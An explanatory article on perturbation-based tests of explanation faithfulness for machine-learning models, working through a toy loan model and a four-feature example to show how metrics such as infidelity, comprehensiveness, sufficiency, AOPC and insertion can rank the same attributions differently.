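# Perturbation tests of explanation faithfulness: how faithfulness, sensitivity and robustness relate, and why no single theory covers them

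## What is a faithful explanation, and why can it not be checked directly?

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves. Most models have no known correct explanation to compare it with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They perturb (deliberately change) the model's input or its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and check whether the explanation fits the result. Many such tests exist, and two of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

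In some settings faithfulness is a legal matter. A lender in the United States that refuses an application must give the applicant the "principal reasons", and under the official interpretation of the rule these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats this as a requirement of faithfulness. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, confirmed that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and regulation that impose the duty still stand.

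### One loan decision, four attributions

Suppose a lender's model takes in three facts about an applicant, or *features*: overdue bills, card debt and income. The *score* is the single number that one reads from the model for the output being explained, arranged so that a higher value means stronger support for that output. For an image classifier it is usually the probability of the predicted class. Here it is a score for refusal, and this made-up model computes it as the smaller of two amounts in thousands of dollars:

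$$s = \min(\text{overdue bills},\ \text{card debt})$$

Income is an input to the model but does not affect the score. The lender refuses anyone whose score is above 0.5. An applicant with 1,000 dollars overdue and 3,000 dollars of card debt has a score of 1, so the lender refuses them.

An *attribution* explains the refusal by scoring each feature's importance to this one output. A *rationale* only names a set of important features, which is roughly what the applicant receives in the post. People often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the few features with the highest scores.

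The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for every pixel of a photograph. They reasoned that even a very non-linear model is approximately linear close to any one image, and that the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation.

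Occlusion removes a feature and measures how far the model's score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs, and the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Every input feature must have a value, so removing one means replacing its value with another, called the *baseline*, such as zero, a blur or an average. In the loan example, the baseline is an applicant with no overdue bills and no card debt.

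Integrated gradients cure a weakness of the plain gradient. Take a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$ and multiply by the distance travelled:

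$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat-topped example this gives 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions always add up to $s(x) - s(b)$, a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when that person joins, taken over every order in which the staff could arrive. For a model, the features correspond to the employees and the score corresponds to the profit. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that, once we define what it means to remove a feature, Shapley values are the only additive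 attribution with three properties they considered desirable. One of these properties is that the attributions and a base value add up to the model's output.

For the refused applicant the four methods give these numbers:

| Method | Overdue bills | Card debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 0 |

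The formula and the last two rows come from Sundararajan and colleagues, though the loan example does not. They wrote that preferring one of those two results to the other "seems somewhat subjective". Every row is calculated correctly. The gradient credits only overdue bills because they are the smaller amount, and a small change in the other debt would not move the score. Occlusion gives both debts full credit because removing either one takes the score to zero, so its numbers add up to 2 even though the score was only 1. Shapley values split the credit because the score rises only when the second debt is added, and either debt can come second.

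Even in a linear formula, which input matters more can depend on the question being asked. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine an investor who puts 100,000 dollars in A and 1,000 in B, and whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. B matters more if the investor is deciding where to put the next dollar, because an extra dollar in B adds 10 dollars to the final capital, compared with 1.05 for A. But A accounts for more of the final capital, contributing 105,000 dollars to B's 10,000.

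The choice of baseline can change an attribution as much as the choice of method can. Chen and colleagues take two copies of one linear model that differ only in whether they code "male" as 0 or as 1. With an all-zeros baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0 in one copy and −10 in the other, for the same man and the same prediction. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

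### Faithful and convincing

Suppose the applicant also earns very little. "Your income is too low" would then make sense to nearly everyone, but it would be false, because income has no effect on this model. Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing. In their influential opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on keeping plausibility separate from faithfulness. They worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, might mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

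Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) give extreme examples of faithfulness and plausibility in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. People's own account of which features they would use, presented as the model's explanation, would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

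An evaluation can easily confuse plausibility with faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They point out that agreement between a model's rationale and those markings measures plausibility and does not show that the model relied on the passages. They added separate measures of faithfulness, but called the best way of measuring it an open question. Judging attribution maps by eye has the same flaw. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely.

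Definitions of faithfulness also differ on what an explanation should represent. Jacovi and Goldberg want it to represent the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues ask that it represent the model's behaviour for a particular input. The difference matters because a tester who perturbs inputs and watches the score observes only behaviour, so any conclusion about reasoning needs a further assumption.

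### Why there is no ground truth

The loan model is one line long, so anyone can see that it ignores income. The owner of a neural network with millions of parameters can print them all and still not know which features mattered for a given output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, people cannot write correct explanations to test against.

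A strange-looking explanation is not necessarily wrong either. Lyu and colleagues consider a model that sorts text into positive and negative, and an explanation in which it relies mainly on words like "the" and "a". The explanation may be wrong, or a quirk in the training data may have led the model to use those words. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a way to evaluate attributions. They could not think of an empirical technique that would distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and artefacts of perturbing the data, so they turned to axioms instead.

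Researchers can create a ground truth in special cases. Lyu and colleagues describe a set-up in which researchers label reviews at random, so that nothing in the text predicts the labels, and then change every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. A model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation must identify them. Lyu and colleagues consider this a sanity check, because a method that passes may still fail on an ordinary model trained on ordinary data.

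Even complete knowledge of the model would not settle whether an explanation is faithful. We know the whole loan formula, but the table still contains three different answers because we have not decided what the numbers are supposed to mean. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, infer from the disagreement among methods that some of them must be unfaithful, provided that a single truly faithful attribution exists. The loan example gives some reason to doubt that one does. Shanklin and colleagues find the same ambiguity in rationales. "Overdue bills" could mean that the refusal depends on overdue bills, which is true, or that overdue bills alone are enough for a refusal, which is false because the score would be zero with no card debt.

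### Three assumptions behind the tests

Without a ground truth, a test needs an assumption that connects what researchers can observe to whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the evaluations in use and found three such assumptions, which they describe without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process". Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Tests that change the model rely on this assumption. In one, researchers train a second model to mimic the original's predictions while yielding different explanations. Lyu and colleagues object that different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by quite different procedures, so it would be odd to give them all the same explanation.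 Similarly, a loan-score program that adds the two debts and subtracts the larger gets the same number for every applicant as one that takes the smaller debt. The two programs should share an explanation of their behaviour but may need separate explanations of their reasoning.

The objection applies to only one direction of the "if and only if", though. The other direction, that models with different predictions must differ somewhere in their reasoning, is hard to dispute. The parameter randomisation test, in which researchers scramble a model's learned parameters and expect the explanation to change, relies on little more than this second direction.

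According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs "if and only if its reasoning is similar". Under this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it changes a great deal between two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. Tests that change the input slightly depend on this assumption, and so does the use of robustness (nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations) as a sign of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues give a counterexample with two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. The model may label both "cat" with similar confidence but rely on body shape in one and ear shape in the other, in which case faithful explanations of the two decisions would have to differ greatly. They do not recommend robustness as a measure of faithfulness, though they acknowledge that stable explanations are easier to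 understand.

Tests that remove features rely on the *linearity assumption*, which is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others and that the contributions of different parts are "independent from each other". If both are true, erasing the features that an explanation ranks highest should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked ones should not. The loan model violates independence. Removing either overdue bills or card debt lowers the score by 1, but removing both also lowers it by only 1, instead of the 2 that independent contributions would give. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the score change an attribution predicts and the change observed. The predicted change is also a sum of contributions, so no attribution can get all three removals right.

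These assumptions are better suited to refuting faithfulness than to confirming it. Under the prediction assumption, one counterexample pair of inputs disproves faithfulness, while a proof could require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness was a "unicorn" because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. They asked for a graded notion that would let people say when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

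### What a unified theory would be

Six years later, the field has not settled on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

A unified theory might consist of one definition from which the separate criteria follow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a candidate that defines an attribution as faithful relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The attribution's numbers must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. Somebody still has to choose the family, and whether an attribution counts as faithful can depend on that choice.

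The theory could instead keep the criteria separate and specify when each applies. Shanklin and colleagues lean towards this view. They treat faithfulness as one relation between explanation and model, but one that is not fully specified without the explanation's purpose. For the refused applicant, someone would have to decide whether the notice should name both debts, since clearing either would have reversed the refusal, or only the overdue bills, where paying 500 dollars would have been enough.

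## What do perturbation tests have in common, and how can they disagree?

In every perturbation test, a tester changes the input or the model's parameters, measures the effect on the score or on the explanation, and applies a rule for which outcome counts in the explanation's favour. Suppose the notice to the refused loan applicant gives overdue bills as the reason. The tester sets overdue bills to zero, runs the model again and sees the score fall from 1 to 0. If the rule is that removing an important feature should lower the score a lot, the notice passes. A notice that gave income as the reason would fail, because the score would stay at 1 whatever the tester did to income.

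The measurement on its own is neither good nor bad. The rule may call for a large change, a small one or a proportional one, depending on what the tester changed:

| What the tester changes | What the tester measures | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked features | Score | A large change |
| The lowest-ranked features | Score | A small change |
| Many different sets of features | Score | A change in proportion to each set's total attribution |
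| The whole input, slightly | Explanation | A small change |
| The model's parameters, by scrambling them | Explanation | A large change |

In the bottom two rows, the same large change in an explanation counts as a failure if the tester only slightly changed the input, but as a pass if the tester scrambled the model. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal et al., 2022), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes several measures based on small input changes. One takes the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, and lower values are better.

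Tests that change a model's parameters don't always require a large change in the explanation either. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to a model's parameters as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but lists robustness to small parameter changes among the other criteria in use. An explanation can meet both criteria only if small parameter changes can be separated from damaging ones, and the tester has to choose the threshold.

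Rules about the score also differ in the kind of mistake they catch. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts measures of faithfulness into groups. One group requires "no false negatives" (the explanation misses no important feature), and another requires "no false positives" (it includes no unimportant one). An explanation that lists every feature meets the first requirement, while one that lists only one of six important features meets the second.

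A rule also needs a baseline, since a fall of 0.2 in a probability may be large for one text and small for another. Many researchers compare the explanation with a random ranking of the features. *ICE* (2026) uses a random comparison as its criterion, so the words an explanation picks out must do better than randomly chosen words altered in the same way. An explanation can do worse than chance, which a test without a random comparison cannot detect. Even with the comparison, the result depends on how the words are altered, so *ICE* rejects the idea that one intervention can give a single score for faithfulness.

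### Removing features in order

Pixel flipping began with black-and-white images of handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues (2015) flipped the pixels that their attribution method ranked highest and measured the change in the classifier's score. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly.

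Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by attribution. Starting with the top-ranked square, they replaced one square at a time with random values, left the earlier squares scrambled, and recorded the score after each replacement. They stopped after 100 squares, or about 16% of the image, and repeated the process ten times because the values were random. They chose random values to avoid depending on one specialised way of destroying information, because they assumed that a square is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

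Their summary number is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the photograph after $k$ squares have gone, and $L$ for the number of squares removed in all. For one photograph,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\right]$$

The AOPC is the average fall in the score over all the steps, including step zero, before any squares are scrambled. Suppose the score runs 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 as three squares are scrambled one by one. The falls from the starting score are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is 0.4. Scrambling the same squares in a worse order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, for an AOPC of 0.25. Both runs end at the same score, but the first has a higher AOPC because its score falls earlier.

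Samek and colleagues used the AOPC to compare three attribution methods on 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which shares out the network's output backwards through its layers until every pixel has a portion, came first on all three. The gradient did badly, and on one collection its ranking was worse than a random one. Bach, who had proposed relevance propagation, co-authored the comparison, but the team noted, fairly, that the test has no connection with the principle behind the method. They also pointed out that a gradient measures something slightly different, namely which changes to an image would raise or lower the model's score for "car", rather than what produces the current score. The gradient's low AOPC may partly reflect that difference.

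Insertion runs the process backwards. Petsiuk and colleagues, whose procedure Shanklin and colleagues set out along with seven others, start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in batches, highest-ranked first. If the ranking is right, the score should recover quickly. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked features and $x^{S_k}$ the input in which only those features have their original values. Then

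$$\text{Insertion} = \sum_{k} w_k\, s(x^{S_k})$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and make the sum equal to the average height of the curve. Higher is better. The same team's deletion test sets pixels to zero in ranked order and takes the area *under* the curve, so lower is better there. With matching steps and weights, deletion carries the same information as an AOPC, because one equals the original score minus the other.

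An insertion test can separate rankings that a removal test scores the same, as two rankings of the loan model's features show. One goes overdue bills, card debt, income. The other goes overdue bills, income, card debt, which is worse because income has no effect. Removing overdue bills takes the score to zero, and removing more features cannot lower it further, so both rankings get an AOPC of 0.75. In the insertion test, the score stays at zero until both debts are back. This takes two steps under the better ranking and three under the worse one, so they score 0.5 and 0.17 respectively.

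### Testing a short list of reasons

AOPC and insertion evaluate a whole ranking. A rationale has no ranking, only a set of features $R$, so DeYoung and colleagues use two simpler measures in their language benchmark. Both start from the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. *Comprehensiveness* is how far that probability falls when the tester deletes the rationale from the text:

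$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the features in $R$. A high value is good because it means the prediction depended on the rationale. The value can be negative if removing the rationale makes the model more confident in its prediction.

*Sufficiency* is how far the probability falls when the tester deletes everything except the rationale:

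$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

A low value is good here, despite the name, because it shows that the rationale was enough to support the prediction by itself.

The two measures correspond to the two readings of "overdue bills" in the loan notice, as something the refusal depends on and as something that is enough for a refusal:

| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
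|---|---|---|
| Overdue bills | 1 | 1 |
| Overdue bills and card debt | 1 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1 |

A notice that names only overdue bills gets the best possible score on comprehensiveness but the worst possible score on sufficiency, where it does no better than a notice that names income.

If the tester removes features in the same way for both measures, the sufficiency of a rationale is the comprehensiveness of the features it leaves out, because keeping only the rationale is the same as deleting everything else. A low sufficiency value means that removing all of those features together made little difference to the prediction.

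A rationale that includes the entire text would get a perfect result on both measures, so a fair comparison must fix the length. To test attributions, DeYoung and colleagues keep the $k$ highest-scoring words, where $k$ is the average length of the rationales that people marked in that dataset. They acknowledge that this requires choosing a particular threshold. Their alternative, modelled on the AOPC, averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

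### Correlation and noise

None of these measures uses the actual numbers in an attribution. They use its ranking or its top few features, and would give the same result if the top feature scored 5 or 500. *Faithfulness correlation*, which Shanklin and colleagues credit to Bhatt and colleagues, does use the numbers. The tester draws many random sets $S$, each of $n$ features, and replaces the features in each set with their baseline values. For every set the tester records how far the score fell and what the attributions $\phi_i$ of the removed features add up to. The result is the Pearson correlation between the two:

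$$\text{Corr}_S\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\right)$$

For the loan applicant, removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 1, 1 and 0. The occlusion attribution (1, 1, 0) equals those drops, so its correlation with them is 1. The Shapley attribution (½, ½, 0) is half the size but also has a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. The gradient attribution (1, 0, 0) has a correlation of 0.5.

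If the tester removes two features at a time instead, the test gives no result. Every pair of loan features includes at least one of the debts, so every removal lowers the model's output by exactly 1, and the correlation is undefined because the drop never varies.

Infidelity is stricter about scale. With $I$ for a perturbation, written as a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature, its formula is

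$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the predicted change, calculated by multiplying each feature's attribution by the amount subtracted from that feature and adding up the results. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the perturbations the tester might draw.

The last two tests add noise and remove nothing. Agarwal and colleagues take tabular data, such as credit records, and add random amounts to the $k$ highest-ranked features to produce an altered input $x'$. The *prediction gap on important features*, or PGI, is the average size of the change in the predicted probability:

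$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|s(x) - s(x')|\,\right]$$

The *prediction gap on unimportant features*, or PGU, uses the same formula but adds noise to all the features outside the top $k$. A large PGI and a small PGU are both good. The reported figures combine the results for different values of $k$.

If the tester removed features instead of adding noise, PGI would be the absolute value of comprehensiveness, and PGU would be the absolute value of sufficiency. The sign matters when a feature counts against the prediction, because deleting that feature raises the model's score for the prediction. This is a bad result on comprehensiveness but a good one on PGI. An explanation can therefore score well on PGI by finding features with influence in either direction, but scores well on comprehensiveness only by finding features that supported the output.

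Adding noise and removing features can also lead to different conclusions about whether a feature matters, as the gradient and occlusion did for the applicant's card debt.

### The number of tests

These seven or eight tests are a small sample. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) systematically searched the literature for ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the measures in them into 41 groups of similar methods. None of the 30 earlier reviews they list counted more than 90 measures. Their search dates from January 2025, so newer tests are missing.

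Only some of the 41 groups test faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues classify the groups by seven qualities, including "fidelity", parsimony, plausibility and what they call continuity. Inconsistent names add to the confusion. Some of the reviews they list use "faithfulness" where others use "fidelity" or "correctness", and some use "robustness" where others use "stability".

Tests within one group can still differ a good deal. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, describes online a group of tests that compare attributions with observed changes in the score. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both belong to this group. Some tests in the group perturb all the features at random, some zero one or a few features at a time, and others change subsets of a fixed size. They may compare the change in the score with the raw attributions, with attributions scaled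 by the size of the perturbation, or with the sum of attributions over the changed features. They measure the mismatch with a correlation or a mean squared error. Even without the choice of baseline, these options allow up to eighteen combinations, though some would make little sense.

*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting state of evaluation as "fragmented, difficult to calibrate, and lacking cohesive theoretical grounding". Having many tests would do little harm if they all ranked explanations in the same order, because a researcher could use the one that takes the least compute and ignore the rest.

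### Four features, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the criteria do not always rank explanations the same way. They call two criteria *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, there are two explanations of the same output that the criteria rank in opposite orders, without ties. A single case is enough, and they construct one that covers three criteria at once.

Their model has four features, each of which is either present or absent. The input to explain has all four present and gets a score of 20. Removing features lowers the score as follows:

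| Features removed | Remaining score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 19 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 19 |

The score is zero when fewer than two features are present. The model is reasonable, because adding a feature never lowers the score, and dividing every score by 20 gives probabilities without changing any ranking.

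The score of 20 has three candidate explanations. Attribution A gives the features 12, 3, 2 and 1. Attribution B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1, and attribution C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3.

To calculate infidelity, Shanklin and colleagues remove one feature at a time. The observed falls are 12, 3, 2 and 1, which match A's numbers exactly, so A has an infidelity of 0, the best possible score. B is wrong by 10 on feature 1 and by 1 on each of features 2 and 3. Its squared errors are 100, 1, 1 and 0, which average to an infidelity of 25.5. C is wrong by 10 on feature 1 and by 2 on each of the others, so its infidelity is 28.

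Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need a rationale, so each attribution's two highest-scoring features serve as its rationale: features 1 and 2 for A, 2 and 3 for B, and 3 and 4 for C. C has the highest comprehensiveness, because removing its pair lowers the score by 19, to 1, compared with 15 for B's pair and 14 for A's.

To test sufficiency, the tester keeps the pair and removes the other two features. The score falls from 20 to 1 with A's pair (a fall of 19), to 6 with C's (a fall of 14), and to 7 with B's (a fall of 13). A smaller fall is better here, so B does best.

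The same scores also settle the AOPC over all four removals, and insertion with an all-absent starting point, neither of which is part of the published example:

| Test | A (12, 3, 2, 1) | B (2, 4, 3, 1) | C (2, 1, 4, 3) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (low is good) | 0 | 25.5 | 28 | A |
| Sufficiency, two features (low is good) | 19 | 13 | 14 | B |
| Comprehensiveness, two features (high is good) | 14 | 15 | 19 | C |
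| AOPC (high is good) | 13.2 | 11.6 | 12.2 | A |
| Insertion (high is good) | 7.5 | 9 | 8.25 | B |

A comes last on comprehensiveness but first on AOPC, although both tests remove the highest-ranked features and count a large fall in the score as good. The only difference is that comprehensiveness measures the fall after two removals, while AOPC averages it over every step. A ranks feature 1 first, and removing it lowers the score by 12. C starts with feature 3, whose removal lowers the score by only 2. C overtakes A at the second step, but A still has the larger average fall. DeYoung and colleagues' two ways of handling length could therefore favor different explanations too.

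This happens because the model's features interact. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, so if their contributions were independent, removing both would lower it by 3, but it falls by 19. While features 1 and 2 are present, the score stays high if either 3 or 4 remains and collapses only when both are removed. A tester who removes features one at a time therefore finds that 3 and 4 hardly matter, while one who removes them together finds that almost the whole score depends on them. No list of four numbers, one per feature, can record both facts. The two debts in the loan model raise the same difficulty.

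If the model added up its features, with contributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1, attribution A would be the best of the three on every test in the table. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would also rank any two rationales of the same length in the same order. The contributions inside and outside a rationale would together total 18, so a rationale that gained on one measure would gain equally on the other.

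Interaction is the reason that no attribution in the example does best on every test, but a smaller disagreement would remain without it, because infidelity depends on the size of the numbers and comprehensiveness only on which features rank highest. Take A with all its numbers doubled, (24, 6, 4, 2), and a rival, (12, 2, 3, 1), which is right except that the values for features 2 and 3 are swapped. Infidelity favours the rival, which scores 0.5 against 39.5 for the doubled version. Comprehensiveness favours the doubled version, because removing its top two features, 1 and 2, lowers the output by 15, while removing the rival's top two, 1 and 3, lowers it by 14.

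Results from near-additive models fit this account. Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods, including a random one, on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. On a dataset of home-credit applications, the best methods on both tests were the gradient, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. All three had a PGI of 0.076 and a PGU of 0.073, compared with 0.039 and 0.098 for random attributions. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the leading methods on PGI and PGU were similar for small neural networks, so the two tests can agree even when a model can represent interactions.

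An artificial example with hand-picked scores shows that two tests can rank explanation methods in opposite orders, but not how often they do. DeYoung and colleagues' results include such reversals on real text. They compared the gradient with attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. On film reviews, the gradient had better comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129, where higher is better), but attention had better sufficiency (0.097 to 0.112, where lower is better). The same reversal appears on five of their seven datasets. On three of those five, the gradient's comprehensiveness was better than that of random scores, but its sufficiency was slightly worse.

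These figures are averages over whole test sets, so they do not establish a reversal for any particular text, and the gaps in sufficiency are small, between 0.009 and 0.015. The two measures agreed on the best method for all seven datasets, LIME for six and the gradient for the seventh, so they conflicted only in how they ranked the weaker methods.

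## Why does each choice of perturbation favour a different attribution method?

Changing only the perturbation can reverse a test's ranking of two attributions for the same model and input. Infidelity is a clear example, because one can calculate which attribution has the lowest infidelity for any choice of perturbations. For several simple choices, that attribution comes from a familiar method such as the gradient or occlusion.

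### Infidelity and its best attribution

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, built infidelity out of an earlier correlation test by Ancona and colleagues, which set features to zero. They wanted to allow any perturbation, and they replaced the correlation with a squared error because it is easier to optimise. Their definition is

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

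The tester subtracts the amounts in $I$ from the input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by $\phi^{\top} I$, and the square brackets hold the fall that the tester observes. The tester draws $I$ from the probability distribution $\mu$, which is the only thing left to choose once we have a model, an input and an attribution.

To find the best attribution for a given $\mu$, write $\Delta(I)$ for the observed fall and multiply out the square:

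$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \phi^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\,\phi \;-\; 2\,\phi^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[\Delta(I)^2]$$

This is a quadratic in $\phi$, so its lowest point is where the derivative is zero. If the matrix $\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]$ has an inverse, that point is

$$\phi^{*} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[I\,\Delta(I)]$$

This is a least-squares regression. Each perturbation is a data point, the amounts subtracted are the explanatory variables, the fall in the score is the outcome, and the attributions are the coefficients. The regression has no intercept because subtracting nothing leaves the score unchanged. Yeh and colleagues write the same solution as a weighted average of integrated gradients, one for each line from $x - I$ to $x$, and liken it to smoothing an explanation over nearby inputs.

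### What different perturbations yield

Suppose the tester picks one feature at random and subtracts a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ from it. No two features ever change together, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each feature, with the solution

$$\phi_i = \frac{s(x) - s(x - \varepsilon e_i)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this becomes the gradient.

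If the tester instead moves the chosen feature all the way to its baseline $b_i$, the solution has the same form, with $x_i - b_i$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Multiplying each $\phi_i$ by $x_i - b_i$ turns it from a rate of change into a total contribution, which is the occlusion score. The gradient and occlusion therefore differ only in the size of the step, which is why they gave different numbers for the refused applicant's card debt.

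If the tester always moves every feature to the baseline at once, there is only one data point, and one equation for $d$ unknowns:

$$\sum_i \phi_i\,(x_i - b_i) = s(x) - s(b)$$

This is the completeness property. Every attribution that satisfies it has an infidelity of 0, and the matrix has no inverse because the test doesn't separate one feature's effect from another's. A perfect result on this version of the test therefore means very little. Integrated gradients achieves one, but so does an attribution that assigns the whole refusal score to the applicant's income, provided that the baseline applicant has a different income.

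Shapley values need removals of every size. A set of $k$ features out of $d$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

where $\binom{d}{k}$ is the number of sets of that size. With four features, each single feature has a weight of 1/4, each pair 1/8 and each set of three 1/4. At $k = d$ the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight forces the attribution to predict the removal of everything exactly. Shapley values are therefore the attribution that satisfies completeness and, within that limit, has the smallest weighted squared error on the partial removals.

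### Two features multiplied together

The smallest model for which these methods' attributions differ is $s = x_1 x_2$. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the score is 1, and it falls to 0 whether the tester removes the first feature, the second or both. The gradient and occlusion both give (1, 1), while integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (½, ½).

The output falls by 1 whether the tester removes one feature or both. When the tester removes one feature at a time, (1, 1) correctly predicts a fall of 1 each time, while (½, ½) predicts ½, a squared error of 0.25. When the tester removes both features, (1, 1) predicts a fall of 2, a squared error of 1, while (½, ½) correctly predicts 1.

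| Attribution | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, both removed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): gradient, occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½): integrated gradients, Shapley values | 0.25 | 0 |

The ranking reverses, although the definition, the model and the input all stayed the same.

A tester could mix removals of one feature with removals of both. If a share $p$ of the removals takes out both features, the infidelity of (1, 1) is $p$ and that of (½, ½) is $0.25(1-p)$, so (½, ½) has the lower infidelity when $p$ is above 1/5. The attribution with the lowest infidelity gives each feature $(1+p)/(1+3p)$. If the three possible removals are equally likely, $p$ is 1/3 and each feature gets ⅔, which none of the four methods gives. The infidelity is then 1/9. Some error remains whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, because no pair of values fits both kinds of removal exactly.

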